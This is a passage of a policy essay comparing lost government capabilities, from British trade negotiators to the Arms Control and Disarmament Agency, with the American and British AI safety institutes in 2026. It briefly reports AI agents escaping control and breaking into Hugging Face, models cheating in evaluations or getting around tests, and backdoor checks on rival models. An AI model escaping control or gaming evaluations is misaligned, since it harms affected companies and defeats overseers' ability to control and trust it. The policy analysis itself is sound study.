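Britain let its trade negotiating skills lapse because it did not need them. For about 40 years, the European Commission negotiated trade agreements for all members of what became the European Union. When Britain voted to leave in June 2016, it had about 45 trade policy officials, whose job was to support the Commission. That figure comes from the new trade department's head of recruitment, quoted in Civil Service World's *Department for International Trade hiring "almost exclusively from Whitehall", says recruitment chief* (2016).

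Staff numbers recovered quickly. *Establishing the Department for International Trade* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2016) reports that the Department for International Trade more than doubled its trade policy staff in three months, almost entirely by recruiting from other parts of the government. The team later passed 300, and one round of hiring attracted 1,608 applications for 96 jobs, according to the department's *DIT is attracting top talent to trade team*. *Preparing for trade negotiations* (National Audit Office, 2019) reports that the trade policy group had a budget of £55.1 million by 2018–19.

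Britain had not conducted its own trade negotiations since the 1970s, so few of the recruits from inside government can have led one. The department therefore brought in some experience from abroad. Its chief adviser on negotiations, Crawford Falconer, had worked on trade policy for more than 25 years, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for International Trade*. He gained much of that experience working for New Zealand. One critic of the hiring, quoted in Civil Service World's *Whitehall hiring policy ‘could be undermining UK trade talks’*, advised Britain to practice first on smaller and friendlier countries, such as Singapore, New Zealand and Australia.

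Organizing these people also took time. Rutter (2018), in *DIT gears up for negotiations as it completes recruitment of trade commissioners*, reported that in July 2018, two years after the referendum, the department was still discussing how to structure its negotiating teams. The following year, the National Audit Office warned that the coming deals would need specialist skills and staff from other departments, according to Civil Service World's *NAO flags staff shortages at Department for International Trade*.

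Britain signed its first wholly new trade agreement, with Australia, in December 2021, five and a half years after voting to leave the European Union. It could not formally negotiate until it left in January 2020, so learning to negotiate did not take all of that time. The signing also doesn't show whether the negotiators got good terms.

### Eight capabilities compared

The table sets out how governments lose and regain each capability. Where possible, the times start when a government began trying to recover it.

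| Capability | How it decays | What restores it | Longest documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Congress repeals it or stops funding it | A new law or new money | About 2 years: a separate verification post, 1998 to 2000 |
| Access to decision-makers | Leaders stop listening, or another layer of officials comes between | A leader who wants the advice | 4 years: ACDA after the purge, 1973 to 1977 |
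| Headcount | Resignations, hiring freezes and layoffs | Money and recruitment | About 2 years: GAO's technology team, 2019 to 2021 |
| Negotiating experience | Negotiators retire or change jobs | Real negotiations, or hiring people who have taken part in them | 5½ years: British trade, 2016 to 2021 |
| Technical skill | Staff stop practicing and then leave | Practice with real equipment | 8 years: Fogbank, 2000 to 2008. Plutonium pits remain unfinished after more than 11 years |
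| Records | Staff do not write down their reasons, or nobody can interpret the files | Interviews and new research | About 1 year: the missing impurity in Fogbank, 2007 to 2008 |
| Relationships with foreign counterparts | Contact stops and people on both sides move on | Regular contact, if the other government agrees | Not restored after more than 6½ years: inspections in Russia, since 2020 |
| Career path for specialists | Promotions go to people with other experience | Senior posts for specialists and new promotion rules | No documented recovery: the State Department, a problem in 2004 and still one in 2014 |

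Some of these rebuilding times include delays that had little to do with lost knowledge. NNSA spent years building factories for Fogbank and pits, and Britain had to wait until it left the European Union. How long it takes to regain access and foreign relationships depends on politics. ACDA regained its influence in 1977 because the country elected Jimmy Carter, and American inspectors cannot return to Russia until the Russian government lets them in.

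The career path may be the most important item in the table, because it affects how many experienced people stay. GAO's *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped in Restructuring Arms Control* (2009) cites the inspectors' finding that junior civil servants had poor promotion prospects because there were too many managers at the top. The State Department could change its promotion rules in a few months, but it would need years to learn whether the change had worked, because a young specialist takes a decade or more to become a senior one.

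### Is experience slower to restore than structure?

Former officials often argue that a government can reorganize its agencies in a day but cannot replace 20 years of experience. Britain's experience after the Brexit referendum partly supports this argument. The government created a new trade department within weeks, and had increased its trade policy staff more than sixfold long before it signed a new agreement. NNSA likewise could make its laboratories and factories give Fogbank top priority, but they still needed about a year to find out what was wrong with it.

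In OTA's case, by contrast, the institution has been slower to rebuild than the expertise. The United States has never lacked scientists who could advise Congress, and GAO hired more than 50 people for its team in two years, but after 31 years Congress has not reopened an independent office. Similarly, the ACDA director's separate access to the President ended in 1999 and has not returned, although the government recovered enough negotiating experience to conclude New START in 2010.

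A government can also hire experienced people from outside. Britain found Falconer abroad, and Gottemoeller came to the State Department from a research organization. But this works only while other employers still have people with the right background. Trade officials can gain experience in many countries, but few people outside the American and Russian governments have ever inspected Russian missile bases.

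Some evidence against the claim comes from a car factory. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed almost 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned model and a new way of working. The first shift started with about 70 defects per car and cut them by more than 80 percent in eight weeks. New workers then watched the first shift for a week before starting a second shift. Almost from its first day, the second shift made fewer mistakes than the first, which had nearly two months more practice. Worker absences also had little effect on quality. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge gained was in the plant's equipment and organization, so replacing individual workers mattered little.

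That may be partly true of arms control, where keeping an office and its routines could preserve some of its knowledge even as people left. Gottemoeller's delegation, for example, benefited from START I's established inspection procedures. But the second shift could watch people who were already doing the job. In 2009 Washington had no other strategic arms talks for its officials to watch, and the routine for sending instructions to a delegation had fallen out of use.

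The claim is more accurate if it covers only the period after a government decides it wants a capability back. From that point, the government can usually create and staff an office before the people in it have much experience. The decision itself depends on politics, and for OTA the wait has been longer than any retraining period in the table.

The table also covers only a few cases, most of which attracted attention because something went wrong. Offices that lost experienced staff and recovered without trouble would appear in fewer audits and memoirs, so the table may make rebuilding look slower than it usually is.

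### Cheap ways to preserve capability

Good records cost little, and they stay useful longest when they include reasons. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of OTA's reports were still useful, although the office had closed in 1995. But Congress still needed new analysts for newer subjects, such as the environmental effects of generative AI, which GAO recently studied. Arms control negotiators need to know why their predecessors rejected a clause and what each side thought a phrase meant. The State Department could record much of this by interviewing negotiators as they leave, while they still remember the arguments.

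A reserve list of retired staff would let a new delegation consult them directly. Maintaining it would mean keeping addresses current and helping people renew their security clearances, which would cost far less than employing them. The list would be useful for about the length of a career. A delegate who was 45 when the presidents signed New START is 61 now and could still advise or train a team. Britain could hardly have used such a list in 2016, because an official who was 35 when the country joined the European Community in 1973 would have been 78. Some of the specialists the State Department dismissed in 2025 may also refuse to help.

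Outside experts can supplement a reserve. Graves and Lips recommended that GAO bring in specialists for short projects, as OTA and some research agencies had done. This practice keeps an office in touch with new technology, but it is a poor way to preserve negotiating experience because people on short contracts take much of what they learn with them when they leave.

Exercises are probably the most efficient way to keep negotiators in practice, because they need no foreign government's consent and let people practice working together. The inspection teams have used them since 1988. The State Department could hold a mock negotiation every year, with one group playing Russia or China while the agencies write instructions and the National Security Council's staff settle their disputes. Officials would practice the routines that Brooks found missing in 2009. A few weeks a year would not keep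 a team at full strength, but the forgetting model suggests that even a little regular practice preserves much more skill than none. The usefulness of these exercises, like that of the inspectors' exercises, would depend on how well Americans can play Russians.

Joint verification research costs more, but it can maintain foreign relationships as well as technical skill. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of monitoring a treaty. Similar work today could test ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Research with Britain or other allies would keep American scientists in practice, but it would not maintain contacts with Russian and Chinese experts. The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in November would be a good place to propose a joint experiment, since the three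 governments could begin one without first agreeing on any limits.

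## What the precedent suggests for AI safety institutes

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Like ACDA, the American and British institutes are small groups of specialists who advise larger and more powerful departments about one kind of risk. Neither faces abolition, but between April and July 2026 the American institute lost two directors, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, even though public worry about AI was growing.

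### The American center

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards, and has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations," as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government now calls AI in general "super intelligence." *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

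Congress has never passed a law establishing the center. According to NIST, its role comes from a designation by Lutnick and seventeen tasks assigned to it in President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, looks for backdoors in models from rival countries, and helps develop voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, whereas ACDA had no comparable duty to promote the weapons it assessed.

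The center cannot require AI companies to submit models for testing, so it relies on voluntary agreements with them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements seem to have survived, since the center's jobs page, updated on 30 September, still lists a team that manages partnerships with leading AI companies (NIST 2026). Neither that team nor the one that assesses the most advanced models was hiring.

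Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ACDA had $41.5 million in its last year, when a dollar bought much more, and its supporters considered it badly underfunded. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the center, says $15 million is too little for the center's tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

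### The center's troubles in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

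In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let it resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either began after that report or allowed some exceptions. In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

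The government's wider testing policy is also hard to examine. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

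The center's weakness was clearest when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the tests had little effect on it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker active in AI policy, and the article argues for a stronger center. Still, its account resembles Gerard Smith's experience in SALT I, when the people closest to the President settled important matters without the specialist agency.

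### The British institute and the international network

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Like the American center, it has no statute of its own and cannot regulate companies.

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American center's money and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press, which counted only the center's $10 million appropriation, put the British budget at about eight times that amount. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

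The British institute also seems to get more out of its access to companies. OpenAI's published safety information on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found. This is an imperfect measure, because companies choose what to publish and the American center may report its findings privately. The British institute's ties to the rest of government are better documented. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, who took over in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

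The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing. They also helped start an international network of such institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. The network lets members compare testing methods, but it is not based on a treaty and has no right to inspect anyone.

### Bills before Congress

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A draft from nine days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains these main terms:

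- The center would have $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.
- Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- The Commerce Secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages.
- The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the Vice President.
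- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not release a company's information without its consent.
- The center would have no power to regulate.
- The law would expire after five years.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte of California, called $20 million for the center "insufficient". He offered an amendment in committee to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop. House rules keep such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for the center, according to Transformer.

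Obernolte has also made two proposals that are more ambitious. His draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also move the center out of NIST and have it license and oversee the private organizations that audit AI models. But the draft would override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed. In July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

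Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The institutes beside ACDA

| | ACDA in 1997 | American center in 2026 | British institute in 2026 |
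|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes, since 1961 | None | None |
| Budget | Its own; $41.5 million in its last year | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus a loan | About $80–90 million, through its department |
| Reports the law requires | Several, including on treaty compliance | None under a statute of its own | None under a statute of its own |
| Access to leaders | By law, principal adviser to the President, with a place at the National Security Council | Informal reporting to a White House office | Technology chief also advises the prime minister |
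| Work fixed by law or treaty | Treaty commissions and reviews of nuclear cooperation agreements | None; tasks come from a presidential plan and the Commerce Secretary | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Specialists and careers | Power to hire its own experts, but senior posts vacant | Respected technical staff, an acting director and little hiring | Recruits with technical and intelligence backgrounds |
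| Outside support | Arms control groups and some senators | Members of both parties, OpenAI and several think tanks | Companies that act on its findings |

In 1997 ACDA had nearly everything that the American center's supporters now want for it, but ACDA closed two years later. The center's main advantage over ACDA is political support, since ACDA never had a large industry asking Congress to increase its funding.

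### What a statute would do

ACDA's statute delayed its abolition but did not prevent it. State Department officials were proposing to absorb the agency by 1992, but they had to wait until 1998 because only Congress could abolish it. In those six years ACDA helped win the indefinite extension of the NPT and negotiate the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. By comparison, Lutnick changed the American center's name and purpose with an announcement. A future Commerce Secretary could probably dissolve it almost as easily, although Congress would have a say over the money it had set aside.

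The House bill would give the center less protection than ACDA had. Ending ACDA took a majority in Congress, whereas the center would expire after five years unless a majority voted to keep it. If Congress were paying little attention to the center at that point, it could close the center by doing nothing. There is a reasonable case for the expiry date, since the center is young, its field is changing fast, and a forced review could produce a better law, but the review would be less useful if few people were paying attention.

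The bill would not have protected Burns either, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director and the draft sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal. A statute also cannot guarantee funding, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed.

### Leaderless but still working

Unfilled posts had crippled ACDA by early 1997, two years before it closed. One hostile committee chairman could keep those posts empty because ACDA's nominees needed the Senate's approval. The American center's director post is also vacant, but it doesn't require Senate approval, so the administration alone created the vacancy and could fill it at any time.

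The vacancy has not stopped the center's technical work. Before Fall resigned, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as usual, and the draft guidance came out four months after he left. The center had little influence over the Mythos decision even when Fall was in charge, so a permanent director would probably help only a little unless the White House wanted to listen.

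A long vacancy may do more harm by driving staff away. Ambassador Ledogar recalled that ACDA's best people left once they saw no future there, and the Associated Press reported departures from the center. Arms control specialists had few other employers, but experienced AI researchers can usually find better-paid jobs at companies, so uncertainty could empty the center faster than it emptied ACDA.

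### Work that cannot wait

Treaties protected the Defense Department's inspectors because a Russian team could land in California and trigger a deadline that the United States had to meet. Nothing similar protects the AI institutes. If the American center stopped testing models, no company or foreign government could accuse the United States of breaking an obligation. The administration halted the center's reports with an instruction. By contrast, the law requires the annual arms control compliance report, and Congress stepped in when the State Department was late with it.

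The House bill would leave publishing evaluations optional, so the administration could again stop publishing them. But the bill's annual report would be useful because it would have to describe any shortage of staff. Nobody has published a count of the arms control specialists who left the State Department in 2025.

Licensing and overseeing auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposes, would come closer to treaty work. Companies would need licensed auditors whether or not the Commerce Secretary was interested in AI, and the center would need skilled people to evaluate those auditors. But a legal duty can turn into paperwork, as the duty to write arms control impact statements did in its early years, when the departments running the weapons programs supplied the arguments. AI companies would likewise supply much of the information in an audit. The draft act would require them to hire an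 auditor but not to act on its recommendations.

Regularly publishing something the public uses would also protect the center. The Associated Press report compares AI testing with car testing, in which a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and shares the results. Car buyers would soon complain if the government stopped publishing crash test results, but the center has not been publishing long enough to have readers who would miss its reports.

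### Influence from inside a department

Absorption into the State Department gave ACDA's staff better access to their colleagues there. The AI institutes were set up inside their departments, although the American center ranks low in the Commerce Department, below the head of NIST, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

In autumn 2026 the White House seems to have brought the center closer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings that AI companies dislike. Others think that being close to Trump could bring the center prominence and money.

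Rose Gottemoeller, who led the New START talks as an assistant secretary of state, worked closely with the White House and got her treaty quickly because Obama wanted one. Richard Nixon's White House, by contrast, bypassed Gerard Smith, the ACDA director who led the SALT talks. Closeness to the White House gives specialists influence when the President wants what they offer, but an informal arrangement gives them no right to be heard and little influence once he doesn't.

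The British institute is the best evidence that an office can be influential without being independent. It is inside a department and has no statutory basis, yet it appears to have more influence than the American center, probably because of its money, size and access to the prime minister. It could lose that influence quickly, because a new prime minister could choose a different adviser and the institute has no legal claim to the role.

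The choice of department also matters. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about an American company's product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Energy has supercomputers and nuclear secrets, Defense has military expertise and State has diplomats. But all three have their own priorities, as the State Department's dispute with ACDA over Pakistan showed. The House draft would let the Commerce Secretary study creating a separate agency within his department. That would give the center more standing, but the conflict would remain.

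### How far the comparison holds

Governments held much of the expertise in ACDA's field, because only they made nuclear weapons and few people outside them had inspected a missile base. In AI, however, companies build the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, came from OpenAI. A government that let its institute shrink could therefore hire experienced people again, as Britain did when it recruited a trade negotiator from abroad.

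This makes a lull less dangerous for AI than it was for arms control. But someone who has tested models for a company may not know what the intelligence agencies know about biological weapons, and may own shares in the company or hope to return to it. Politics can also keep such people out of government. The White House dismissed Burns after four days, partly because of where he had worked.

Knowledge also goes out of date faster in AI safety than in arms control. The START I inspection rules of 1991 were still useful to negotiators in 2009. A test that separates a safe model from a dangerous one may be useless within a year or two, because new models complete it easily or learn to get around it. The center has published research on models that cheat in evaluations, and its jobs page describes work on new ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks. Steady work therefore matters more to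 an AI institute than good archives, since old files would be of little help after a five-year halt. But the institute would have lost less than ACDA's successors did, because much of what its staff knew would have been out of date anyway.

The institutes are also very young. In 1964, three years after its creation, ACDA was losing its arguments with the rest of the government over the NPT, and its most important success was still to come. The American center's bad year may likewise be a poor guide to its future.

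Other writers who compare AI with arms control usually focus on the IAEA or treaty verification. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most capable systems. Mauricio Baker studied nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that countries could make the problems of verifying an AI agreement manageable, but only with substantial preparation. The usual objection is that AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. This objection applies less to a comparison with ACDA, a national agency that prepared its own government's positions. A government needs people for that work whether or not an international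 inspectorate is practical.

### If attention fades

AI risk remains a current concern. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped control and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte said this "underscores the urgency" of the center's mission. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the Associated Press was reporting growing public anxiety.

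Yet the center lost its directors and much of its public voice in the same year. Nixon's White House similarly purged ACDA in 1973, only months after the SALT I agreements had made arms control a great public success. Attention to a risk doesn't guarantee support for the office that studies it, because once a subject becomes important to a President, powerful people want to control it and may see a small expert office as an obstacle.

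If AI caused no serious incident for several years and Congress moved on to other subjects, the center could wither. With no statute and no required work, it could lose staff through unfilled jobs and money through a smaller appropriation, without anyone voting to close it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects interest to come in bursts. He told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, "then some scary thing happens", and the government might suddenly want a bigger center. The government would then have to build on whatever was left, as Gottemoeller did in 2009.

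The agreements with companies and the joint work with Britain would be the most valuable to preserve, because the center cannot restore either without the other party's consent. Contact with Chinese experts would be harder to maintain. The House draft lets the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, but not with those in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. American arms control specialists learned a great deal from years of dealing with their Soviet counterparts. Under this bill, the center's staff would have no such contact with China, the country whose AI they most need to understand.
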